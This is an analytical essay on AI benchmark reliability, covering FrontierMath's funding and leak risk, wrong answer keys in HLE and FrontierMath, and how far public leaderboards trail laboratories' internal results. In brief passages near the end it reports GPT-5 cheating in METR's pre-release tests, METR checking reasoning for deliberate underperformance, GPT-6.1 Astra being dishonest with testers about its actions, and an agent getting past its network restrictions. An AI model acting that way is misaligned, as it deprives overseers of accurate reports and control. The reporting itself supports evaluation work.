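Most of FrontierMath's problems are private, which should protect them from leaks, but OpenAI commissioned and owns the core 300 problems. Epoch did not mention this when it announced the benchmark in November 2024, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced o3 in December, with a score of over 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch then named OpenAI as a sponsor but did not make clear that the company could see the problems and solutions.

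Contributors, researchers and others objected. Many of the mathematicians had not known they were writing questions for an AI company. OpenAI could also have trained its models on the solutions or used the problems to choose among model versions, while its competitors could do neither. Epoch may not share the problems with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI conceded that it should have been more open with contributors and promised to disclose funding and data access from the outset in future. It said that building a benchmark on this scale takes substantial resources, that working with industry sponsors helps give the benchmark more impact in the field, and that Epoch was free to test any model on the problems and publish the results. It also announced that, as a safeguard, OpenAI would receive the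 statements but not the solutions for 50 of the problems, so that Epoch could compare scores on these with scores on the rest.

This safeguard came too late for o3's first score, since Epoch was still finalising the 50 problems when it made the announcement. It is also weaker than a fully hidden set, because a company that has the problem statements could pay mathematicians to solve them, or could write training material on the same topics.

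Fifty problems are enough to detect only a large leak. If all 50 are among the 290 private problems in the old Tiers 1–3, OpenAI has the solutions to the other 240. For a model that scores about 38%, the 95% margin of error on the difference in scores between the two groups would then be nearly 15 points, so a leak that raised the score on the 240 problems by ten points would probably go undetected.

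Indirect evidence suggests that OpenAI's access did not have a dramatic effect. The released version of o3 solved only about 10% of the 290 problems when Epoch tested it, and a model that had memorised most of the solutions would have done far better. By June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3, although Anthropic did not have OpenAI's access to the solutions, so a model can reach a very high score on FrontierMath without it. Neither result rules out a smaller benefit for OpenAI, particularly from being able to test its own models on the problems whenever it liked.

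### Open and closed models

Another way to look for leaks is to compare the gap between open and closed models on public and private benchmarks. Anyone can download an open model's trained parameters, while a closed model is available only through its developer's service. A 2026 analysis on the forum LessWrong used 17 benchmarks to estimate how far open models lagged behind closed ones. The estimated lag was 8–10 months on the eight private benchmarks and 4–6 months on the nine public ones.

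The analysts set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, crossed several thresholds that DeepSeek R1 was the first open model to reach, on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The analysts assigned each lag to the open model's release date, and counted it only once per benchmark if the same pair of models crossed several thresholds together. They then drew a smoothed trend through the roughly 110 remaining lags.

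Few benchmarks had scores for every important model, so the analysts also had to decide whether an untested model would have crossed a threshold first. Claude Opus 4.7 made the initial judgements, and the analysts overruled some that they thought too cautious. They left out thresholds that no open model has reached yet, so the result shows how long open models took to catch up with older closed ones, but can't show how long they will take to match today's best.

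The difference of about four months may arise because open models' developers train more on public benchmarks, or are less careful to remove them from their training data. The analysts think something like this is happening. The method cannot measure total contamination, though, because leaks that helped open and closed models equally would not change the lag.

Several other things could produce the same pattern. One is that the private benchmarks test different abilities. All three benchmarks that the analysts classed as reasoning tests were private, and open models were furthest behind on those, so the comparison can't show whether privacy or subject matters more.

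The way testers run open models could also widen the private lag. To keep questions secret, some testers run the model on other companies' servers instead of the developer's. Epoch does this for FrontierMath, and the analysts do it for their own private benchmark of programming tasks. The hosting companies sometimes run a model badly enough to lower its score.

Another difference is that developers produced many of the older scores on public benchmarks such as MMLU, using their own setups, while independent testers produced most of the scores on private benchmarks. Leaks may even have affected some private benchmarks, in favour of closed models. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath could have helped its models cross thresholds early, which would make open models look further behind.

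The analysis is decent evidence that public benchmarks overstate the abilities of open models relative to closed ones, but weak evidence about the cause. A better test would use the same hosts to run the same open and closed models on public and private questions of the same kind. HLE's private set could have been used for this, at least before its organisers began moving questions out of it.

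## Wrong answer keys and revised question sets

A wrong official answer usually lowers a model's score, because the grader rejects correct responses. While the question set stays the same, these errors can't make scores rise, but they can make them level off early. When the organisers correct the errors, every model's score can jump at once, and readers may mistake the jump for progress.

### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong answers

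A question with a wrong answer key easily passes model screening, because even a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Screening therefore raises the share of questions with wrong keys. If 3% of the 70,000 questions that contributors tried out for HLE had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 16% of the 13,000 that got through.

Human reviewers saw the questions next. According to Scale Labs, the organisers estimated that each review would take three to five minutes and did not expect reviewers to verify a solution if that would take more than five. Reviewers only had to check that the answer made sense as a possible response. After the release, the organisers asked the public to report errors and recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of questions in full. They removed the errors they could confirm before finalising the set in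 April 2025.

Some of the remaining errors are obvious. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about a patient with complete paralysis of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most eye movements. The answer key gave the reticular formation as the site of the damage, but the correct answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

Other corrections are debatable. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a "draft" model propose tokens that the main model accepts or rejects. One question is what share of proposals the main model should accept if the same model does both jobs. The original key's answer was less than 1, because the hardware computes the two steps slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is right in theory, but an engineer who ran the test might well get a share below 1.

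### Three audits of HLE

Estimates of how much of HLE is faulty differ widely, mainly because the auditors counted different things. FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, found that published literature contradicted the official answers to 29% (±3.7%) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions. It published the audit in July 2025 as *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*.

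HLE's organisers gave lower figures in their preprint. Scale Labs describes two rounds of auditing, each on 300 questions, in which experts checked the answers and the question writers could reply to objections. After the first round, the organisers identified common kinds of bad question, such as those that depended on rounded numbers, and removed or revised similar ones. In the second round, on a new sample, the experts still disagreed with 15.4% of the answers, with a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

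The organisers also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions in response to FutureHouse, and found disagreement on about 18%. If they had counted every question that at least one reviewer objected to, the figure would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's. They argue that a single reviewer often misses something. In several cases, one reviewer knew of a crucial source, such as a decades-old paper, that the others did not. Some questions also draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not be able to confirm, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option.

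These are fair points, and FutureHouse's figure is probably somewhat too high. But an answer that specialists still dispute after hearing from its author is a poor basis for marking a model wrong, even if the answer is correct.

Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, while several AI models attempted the question eight times. Internal experts then weighed this evidence and accepted 668 questions unchanged. For the faulty questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, AI models suggested others, and the internal experts chose among them or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. Zhai and colleagues classified the remaining 689 as uncertain.

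| Auditor | Questions covered | What the auditor counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Answers that published literature contradicted | 29% |
| HLE's organisers | Sample of 300 | Answers that experts disputed after the author's reply | 15.4% |
| HLE's organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Answers that experts disputed after the author's reply | About 18% |
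| HLE's organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | Answers that at least one expert disputed | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Questions with any revision, even just to the worked solution | 46% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Questions they could not settle | 28% |

Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but some of the other 73% may also be sound. Zhai and colleagues passed a question only if they had positive evidence that it was sound. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and a good question about poetry or law could easily have been marked uncertain. Many revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in grading.

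Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, and two of the eight models that Zhai and colleagues tested were its own. The published results show no sign that the revision favoured them, though a developer that revises a test could favour its own models by accident, especially if it uses them to find and repair the faults. Qwen3-Max-Thinking gained 8.2 points from the corrections, and four of the six other models in the results table gained more. The table may contain a copying error, since it gives Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Claude Opus 4.5 identical scores before the corrections, both on the full set and on the changed questions.

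### How much wrong keys lower a score

Suppose that a share *e* of the questions have wrong keys, and that a model has a chance *g* of matching a wrong key. If the faulty questions are otherwise as hard as the rest, then

observed score = (1 − *e*) × true score + *e* × *g*

With *e* = 15.4% and *g* = 0, a model that solved every question correctly would score 84.6%, the noise ceiling set by errors in the key. A model with a true score of 60% would score 50.8%. The 54.8% at the top of Scale's HLE table would correspond to a true score of about 65%.

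The ceiling is an estimate. Given the 4-point margin on the organisers' audit alone, it could be anywhere from about 80% to 89%, and an expert's disagreement does not always mean the key is wrong.

Zhai and colleagues measured the effect of errors more directly by running models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections, with five attempts at each question. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or official answer they changed.

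| Model | All, before | All, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gains as 7–10 points overall and 30–40 points on the changed questions, although DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5 overall. The unchanged questions should add almost nothing to the overall gain, so dividing the overall gain by the gain on the changed questions gives the share of questions that changed. For most of the models, this share is about 26%, well below the 46% of questions that received some revision.

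The simple formula predicts the best model's gain more accurately than those of weaker models. With *e* = 15.4% and *g* = 0, it predicts a gain of 7.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro, which gained 7.8, but only 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The formula implies that weaker models should gain less, because they have fewer correct answers that were marked wrong because of errors in the answer key, but most of them gained more.

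The likely reason is that the faulty questions were easier than the rest. Grok 4.1 scored 43% on the repaired questions, but its overall score implies only about 24% on the unchanged ones. HLE's screening would produce this pattern because it usually kept out sound questions that the models found easy, but an easy question with a wrong key could still get in.

The gains could also have two less flattering causes. Because AI models helped to find the faults and propose the repairs, the new keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. The unchanged questions also include many of the 689 uncertain ones, and any wrong keys among these would make the unchanged group look harder than it is. All three causes could contribute, so the measured gains give a reasonable estimate of the effect's size but not a precise correction.

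The corrections did not change the ranking of the models in the results table, but they made the models look less overconfident. When the answer key is wrong, a confident correct answer is scored as a confident error. GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28% on the changed questions and from 45% to 36% overall, so part of the overconfidence measured on HLE comes from errors in the key.

### What a score above the ceiling would suggest

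Leading HLE scores are still well below 84.6%, the share of questions with sound answer keys if the error rate is 15.4%. For a model to score 90%, either the true error rate would have to be lower or the model would have to match at least 35% of the wrong keys, even if it answered every sound question correctly. Because the 15.4% estimate has a margin of error, a lower error rate would be the first explanation to check.

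A model can match a faulty key without having memorised it. It can make the same mistake as the contributor, guess the official option on a multiple-choice question, or work out what a badly worded question was meant to ask. A lenient judge could also accept an answer that doesn't quite match. The more worrying explanation is that the model learned the key in training, including its errors. Matching a very specific wrong number would be strong evidence of this, since few models would reach that number by solving the problem.

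On the questions that Zhai and colleagues changed, models matched the old key between 8% and 20% of the time. The two with the highest rates, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also had the highest overall scores. Some of the old answers were right and only the wording needed repair, so these two models may be better at guessing what a muddled question means. They may also have seen more of the public key in training. Other researchers could test for this by looking only at short-answer questions where the answer changed but the wording didn't, since Zhai and colleagues recorded which part of each question they changed.

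### FrontierMath's corrections

Epoch AI underestimated how many FrontierMath problems had errors. When it published *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. On 11 May 2026, it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. When it released the corrected set a month later, the figure was 42%.

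Better models probably helped to expose the errors. While models fail most problems, organisers can learn little about the key from another wrong answer. Once models can solve most of the sound problems, organisers have reason to recheck any problem where several strong models give the same answer and the key differs.

In the June update, Epoch AI corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and removed five, affecting 43% of those tiers. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven, affecting 38%. Epoch AI called the errors "small but critical" and reported that the corrections raised all scores but left the rankings similar. Even a small error can make models lose a point. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI had found a mistake in the wording of one public problem. Several models had correctly answered the problem as written, but their answer differed from the one its author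 had intended.

If models never matched a faulty key, the old noise ceilings would have been about 57% for Tiers 1–3 and 62% for Tier 4. Leading scores on Tiers 1–3 were already close to the ceiling. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists GPT-5.4 Pro at 50.0% and GPT-5.5 Pro at 52.4%. By the formula, GPT-5.5 Pro was solving about 91% of the sound problems if it matched no faulty keys, or 80% if it matched 15% of them. The old Tiers 1–3 may therefore have been close to saturation in April 2026, even though leading scores were only about 50%.

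OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 51.7% on the old version of Tiers 1–3, and The Decoder reported that it scored about 75% on the corrected Tier 4. Tier 4 is harder, so without the corrections GPT-5.5 should have scored lower on it, but its score was about 23 points higher.

Tier 4's frontier score rose 40 points between May and June, from 48% to Claude Fable 5's 88%, and the formula suggests that most of this jump came from the corrections. With *e* = 38% and *g* = 0, GPT-5.5's 75% on the corrected set becomes about 47% on the old one, just below the 48% record. Fable 5's 88% becomes about 55%, so it might have beaten that record by about 7 points. This estimate is rough because Tier 4 has so few problems and models may have matched some faulty keys.

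### HLE-Rolling

HLE's organisers are keeping the original 2,500 questions fixed and making changes in a separate version, HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs reports that the Center for AI Safety released the latest edition on 17 September 2026, after a year of corrections based on internal checks and feedback from outside experts. The organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set. They intend HLE-Rolling to replace the original once leading models reach the original's noise ceiling.

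Corrections to answer keys tend to raise scores and harder questions lower them, so a model could score higher or lower on HLE-Rolling than on the original. Suppose a model answers 60% of the original questions correctly but scores 50.8% because some answer keys are wrong. Correcting every key would raise its score to 60%. If the organisers then replaced 15% of the questions, on which the model scored 95%, with harder ones on which it scores 20%, its overall score would fall to about 49%, slightly below the original 50.8%.

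If the organisers judged questions easy because current models could answer them, the replacements will slightly favour later models, as the original screening did. HLE-Rolling will keep changing, so a score on it means little without the date of the edition.

### Joining scores from different versions

The cleanest way to continue a series after a revision is to retest older models on the new questions with the same setup, and plot only the new scores. Epoch did this for some notable models, including recent versions of Claude Opus, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. This only works while the older models are available, and developers eventually retire them.

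Testers can regrade stored answers if only the key has changed, but they have to rerun the models if the question's wording has changed. In January 2026, Epoch AI reran a Tier 4 problem after its faulty statement was corrected, testing every model that had scored over 10% on that tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at high effort solved the corrected version. Limiting the rerun saved money, but it gave the weakest models no chance to gain the point.

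Another option is to compare scores on only the questions that both versions share. FrontierMath has 172 unchanged problems in Tiers 1–3 and 31 in Tier 4. Testers can compare old and new scores on these directly if they have kept each model's result on every problem. Using fewer questions makes the scores less precise. For a score of 50%, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 points on the 172 problems and 18 on the 31.

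When only total scores are available, models that have taken both versions can help convert one scale to the other. The adjustment varies by model. Correcting HLE's text-only questions added 7.8 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score and 11.5 to DeepSeek-V3.2's. Using log-odds doesn't remove the difference, since the gains were 0.32 and 0.55. A conversion is therefore safest when it is based on several models and applied to scores close to theirs.

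Without any of these, a chart should leave a gap between the versions. Progress since the revision is then the difference between the new leader's score and those of earlier models on the new version. On the corrected Tier 4, Fable 5 scored 13 points higher than GPT-5.5. That is a far better measure of its advance than the 40-point difference between the two record scores.

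## Why public tables trail laboratories' own measurements

Even a series of scores on one fixed question set can be out of date, because a laboratory sees its own results before anyone else does. The laboratory may wait before announcing a score, outside testers may wait for access to the model, and the papers and annual reports that include the testers' figures may take months to appear. On the day the HLE paper came out in *Nature*, its best score was 12 points below the best in Scale's table. The gap between public tables and laboratories' own results is harder to estimate, but on HLE in early 2026 it was probably between 5 and 20 points.

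### From the first measurement to the announcement

A developer can run HLE or GPQA Diamond on a model long before launch, since the questions are public and a program grades the answers. The model is still changing at that stage. Developers first pretrain it to predict text, then apply reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning teaches models skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A laboratory can therefore collect a series of scores for one model, and the early ones are probably well below the score it publishes.

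Developers have commercial reasons to keep those early scores to themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, released another kind of internal measurement in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), and acknowledged that it gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. Kaplan replied with Anthropic's equivalent figures less than two weeks later, and noted that laboratories rarely share such data.

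Safety testing also takes time. METR, a California nonprofit that tests leading models for dangerous abilities, describes in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) how it examined GPT-5 before release. It used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs that the model was deliberately doing badly, and found many cases of cheating in the process. It also asked OpenAI a checklist of questions to make sure nothing about the tests was misleading.

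Sometimes a laboratory cancels a release because of test results. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that the model did badly on tests of following instructions and was not honest with testers about what it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it had also improved at completing complex tasks. OpenAI must have measured that improvement, but no expert-benchmark score for the model is public.

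High costs can keep a laboratory from ever selling the system that earned a score. OpenAI, for example, never sold the level of computation used for the o3 preview.

### From the announcement to an independent score

How long outside evaluators wait to test a model depends mostly on when the developer gives them access. Epoch tested o3 on FrontierMath only after OpenAI released the model on 16 April 2025, about four months after announcing it. Within two days of the release, Epoch published a score much lower than OpenAI's. ARC Prize had early access and tested a preview of o3 in December 2024. It published GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores on 3 September 2026, the same day the model was released, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

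Some models never get a general release. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations. METR, an independent evaluator, had tested an early version in March, but did not add the result to its public chart of the length of tasks models can complete until 8 May, a month after the announcement.

A restricted model can still have a nearly identical public version. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2, with fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Running HLE on Fable 5.2 therefore gives a rough estimate of Mythos 5.2's score, except perhaps on biology questions that Fable's safeguards block.

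Even with access, testers need money and time. One run of Astra on ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings. HLE is much cheaper to run, but there are many models to test. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between the start of 2026 and 18 November, or nearly one a week. Many of them have several effort settings, and each setting needs a separate run.

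Testers also work at different speeds. Artificial Analysis had rated Claude Sonnet 5.5 on its combined index by 29 September 2026. Scale Labs still marked the same model as new in its HLE table on 24 November. It may have added the score weeks earlier and left the label in place, so the delay was at most eight weeks.

### From an independent score to a paper

*Nature* received the HLE paper on 7 May 2025, accepted it on 25 November and published it online on 28 January 2026. Review and revision took 202 days and production took another 64, for a total of nearly nine months.

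*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports a best score of 25.3%, from GPT-5. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, three months after the journal received the manuscript, so HLE's organisers must have added the score during revision. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in the month the paper was accepted, which was probably too late for its score to be added.

On the day the paper came out, the top model in Scale's table had about 37.5%, and Gemini 3 Pro had 38.3% in the Center for AI Safety's own results. The paper, from the same organisations, reported a best score 12 or 13 points lower. It directs readers to the benchmark's website for newer results, but anyone who cited *Nature* for the state of the art in February 2026 was citing a score from the previous summer.

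A printed figure also becomes more outdated over time because, unlike a table, it can't be updated. The 37.5% that led Scale's table in January 2026 had fallen to eighth place by 24 November. Stanford HAI's annual report for 2026 gives an HLE score of 38.3%, from a model one generation newer than those in the *Nature* paper, but Anthropic reported 56.8% without tools for Mythos Preview that April.

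### What the public knew, and when

The public usually learns of unreleased models without seeing their benchmark scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) revealed some of Anthropic's unreleased models. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended in July, August–September and September–October respectively.

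| Model | How the public heard of it | Access | Expert-benchmark scores made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | OpenAI's announcement, December 2024 | Released 16 April 2025 | December: FrontierMath 25%, GPQA Diamond 87.7% (OpenAI). April: FrontierMath about 10% (Epoch AI) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's announcement, April 2026 | Selected organisations only | HLE 56.8% without tools, 64.7% with tools (Anthropic) |
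| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's warning about its possible hacking abilities, 7 August 2026 | Selected customers from 3 September 2026, then wider release | August: none known. September: HLE 57.2% with tools (OpenAI), FrontierMath Tier 4 97.6% |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | OpenAI's claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, September 2026 | Unreleased at that date | None known |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | *Wall Street Journal* report, 28 September 2026 | Planned for October, then shelved | None known |
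| Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 | METR's report, 5 November 2026 | Unreleased at that date | None known |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic's launch, 9 November 2026 | Released the same day | HLE 74.2% with tools (Anthropic) |
| OpenAI's next internal model | Pachocki's article, 22 November 2026 | Unreleased at that date | None known |

Developers mostly publish expert-benchmark scores for models that somebody can already use or will soon be able to use. The exception in the table is o3, which OpenAI announced four months before releasing it.

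The public learned about the mathematics model from its work. On 6 October, after the claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* relays Pachocki's account of how this began. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and after an upgrade to one of the models, answers to long-standing questions began arriving one after another in a single Slack thread. A FrontierMath score would have added little by then, since Astra had already solved nearly every Tier 4 problem.

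### Lag in months and gap in points

Picture a chart with dates along the bottom and scores up the side, and two rising curves, one for the best score any laboratory has measured and one for the best score in a public table. The lag is the horizontal distance between the curves, in months. The gap is the vertical distance, in points. If scores rise at a steady rate, then

gap = points gained per month × lag in months

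The top score on HLE rose by about 30 points in the benchmark's first year, or 2.5 points a month. At that rate, a public table that lags by four months would be 10 points behind, so when it showed 37.5%, some laboratory would already have scored about 47.5%.

Log-odds, which correct for the S-shape of the curve, give a larger gap. A score of 37.5% has log-odds of −0.51. Four months of growth at 0.17 a month, roughly HLE's early pace, adds 0.68 and raises the log-odds to 0.17, or a score of 54%, so the hidden gap is nearly 17 points. The two estimates differ because the 30-point average includes months when scores were near zero and the curve was shallow. At 37.5% the curve is much steeper, and a monthly gain of 0.17 in log-odds adds about four points.

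If the lag was four months, public scores from the end of May 2026 should match the laboratories' own scores from late January. The second-best score in Scale's November table is 46.5%, so the top score in May was at most that, unless the current leader was already listed then or Scale has since removed a model. The gap is therefore at most 9 points, close to the straight-line estimate and far below the log-odds estimate.

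Developers' own figures were higher. In April, Anthropic reported 46.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Moonshot AI reported 54.0% for Kimi K2.6, though it is unclear whether either model used tools. Anthropic measured 56.8% for Mythos Preview without tools, which is 19 points above 37.5% and slightly above even the log-odds estimate. Anthropic may not have had a model this good in January, but METR tested an early version in March, so Anthropic can't have been very far from having one.

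The straight-line estimate is therefore closer to what outsiders could measure, and the log-odds estimate is closer to a developer's best result. The log-odds estimate deserves little credit for this, because the earlier pace did not continue. Since Gemini 3 Pro, HLE's frontier score in the independent tables has risen by only 0.06 to 0.09 log-odds a month, and four months at that pace would lift 37.5% to between 43% and 46%. Mythos Preview was a large jump, but its score was slow to appear in the independent tables, if it appeared at all.

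The same lag can produce very different gaps on other benchmarks. The best independent score on GPQA Diamond rose by less than a point between February and September 2026, so a four-month delay hardly matters. On the old FrontierMath Tier 4, the record rose from 31% in January to 48% in May, so a table four months out of date in May would have understated it by 17 points.

### How far ahead the internal models are

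People who discuss AI online often use the rule of thumb that internal models are about six months ahead of public ones, though others in the same discussions reject it. They disagree partly because they start counting from different points. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after it finished pretraining the model in August 2022. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in early 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained nine to twelve months before. But Anthropic had released two versions of that model, in June and October 2024, and he didn't say which he meant, so the lag could have been two to nine months.

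Counting from the end of pretraining overstates how long public tables lag behind laboratories' own measurements. After pretraining alone, a model does not yet reason at length about exam questions, and its best scores come after months of further work. It is better to count from the day a laboratory first measured the score it later published, but developers almost never give that date.

A much lower estimate comes from a chart in METR's report on Anthropic. It uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. In the LessWrong post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) points out that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on the chart as two public models, and takes them to be other versions of the same pretrained models. Model 2 and the early Model 3 score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than their public counterparts,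 which is about three weeks of progress at the recent pace of 29 points a year.

Three weeks seems too short to be the laboratory's whole lead, because the calculation leaves out Model 4, the newest model, which scored very well. The estimate also depends on the assumed rate of improvement. At Anthropic's earlier rate, which was about half as high, the same 1.6 points would take nearly six weeks. Still, dprkay's figure does suggest that an unreleased version of a model need not be much better than the version on sale.

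gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, guesses that the OpenAI mathematics model behind the Navier–Stokes result was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model that shared its pretraining. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so if the guess is right, OpenAI had at least part of that model's ability about two months before its customers did. GPT-6 Astra reached its first customers nearly four weeks after OpenAI first warned about it. Anthropic's Model 2 was still unreleased on 5 November, more than three months after its training run ended.

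These cases suggest a typical lead of at least one to three months in 2026. The lead could be six months, but the cases can't show this because they count from the day the public heard of the model or the month its training ended, rather than from the laboratory's first measurement. They are also a poor sample, since outsiders can't count the models that laboratories haven't disclosed. I think a claim of a year or more would need much better evidence than anyone has offered.

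### Competition, safety holds and faster research

Developers face considerable commercial pressure to release a finished model, because it earns nothing while they hold it back and a rival may overtake it. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to the most capable models rose 3.5-fold per active business user between 20 April and 22 November 2026. TecAdmin notes that all three big American laboratories released new flagships within ten days that November.

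Frequent releases keep the public score more current, even if each model spends just as long in testing. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November, or one every two to three months. Suppose a laboratory releases a new model every two and a half months and holds each one for two months after measuring its score. The best public score is two months old on release day and four and a half months old just before the next release, which brings it back to two.

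A laboratory that shortens the hold can also make progress look faster than it is. If it cuts the hold from four months to one, the public sees three extra months of progress at once, and public scores jump even though research has not sped up. The laboratory cannot keep doing this, because a hold cannot be shorter than zero.

Safety holds lengthen the lag between a laboratory's own results and the public tables. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later. Engadget reports that OpenAI planned to keep using GPT-6.1's base model for later versions, so the public probably still got much of its ability, but later. A pause in training slows the laboratory as well. Digital Trends describes one in which OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and any tool use by its most capable systems after an agent got past its network restrictions. During such a pause, the lag grows,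 but the gap in scores need not, because the laboratory produces no new results.

Faster research can widen the gap between public tables and laboratories' own results even if the lag stays the same. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores on AECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the newer rate of 29 points a year, a four-month lag puts public tables nearly 10 points behind on that index, up from about 5.

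Unreleased models contribute to that estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7, and that METR got a higher figure because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be read as one jump, when the first Mythos model arrived, with no change of pace before or after, and that the internal models rule this out. (Mowshowitz is the blogger who writes as thezvi.)

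He may be right about the single jump, but the internal models change the number very little, and the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the margin of error. dprkay also found that a jump with Mythos plus a speed-up of about 1.6 fits the same data quite well. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

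OpenAI's data show a sharper change. Pachocki's measurements are of log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures and found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the loss fell by less than 0.01 during a four-month delay. At the new rate it falls by about 0.05, more than half the drop from GPT-3.5 (0.99) to GPT-4 (0.91).

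This pace may not last. gw thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the research accumulated in that time all at once, so the fall would reflect a cleared backlog. OpenAI attributes most of the fall to long-term investment in research and computing, and only part to automation. The held-out data set is also small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, although he doubts it.

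Competition seems to have affected release dates more than safety holds did for most of 2026, judging by how often new models came out. But a shorter delay before release does not necessarily narrow the gap in scores. If a laboratory halves its delay while its research doubles in speed, public scores trail its own by as many points as before.

### What developers disclose and what outsiders can check

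Outsiders can repeat a developer's tests on a released model to see whether the scores are plausible, but for an unreleased model they depend on what the developer chooses to show. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and to send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It does not require them to publish benchmark scores for models they keep in-house. The White House Accord of September 2026, which six companies signed, is voluntary.

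METR has taken the closest look of any outside group, spending eleven weeks at Anthropic and holding about fifteen interviews. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish said it did so because the material was commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse.

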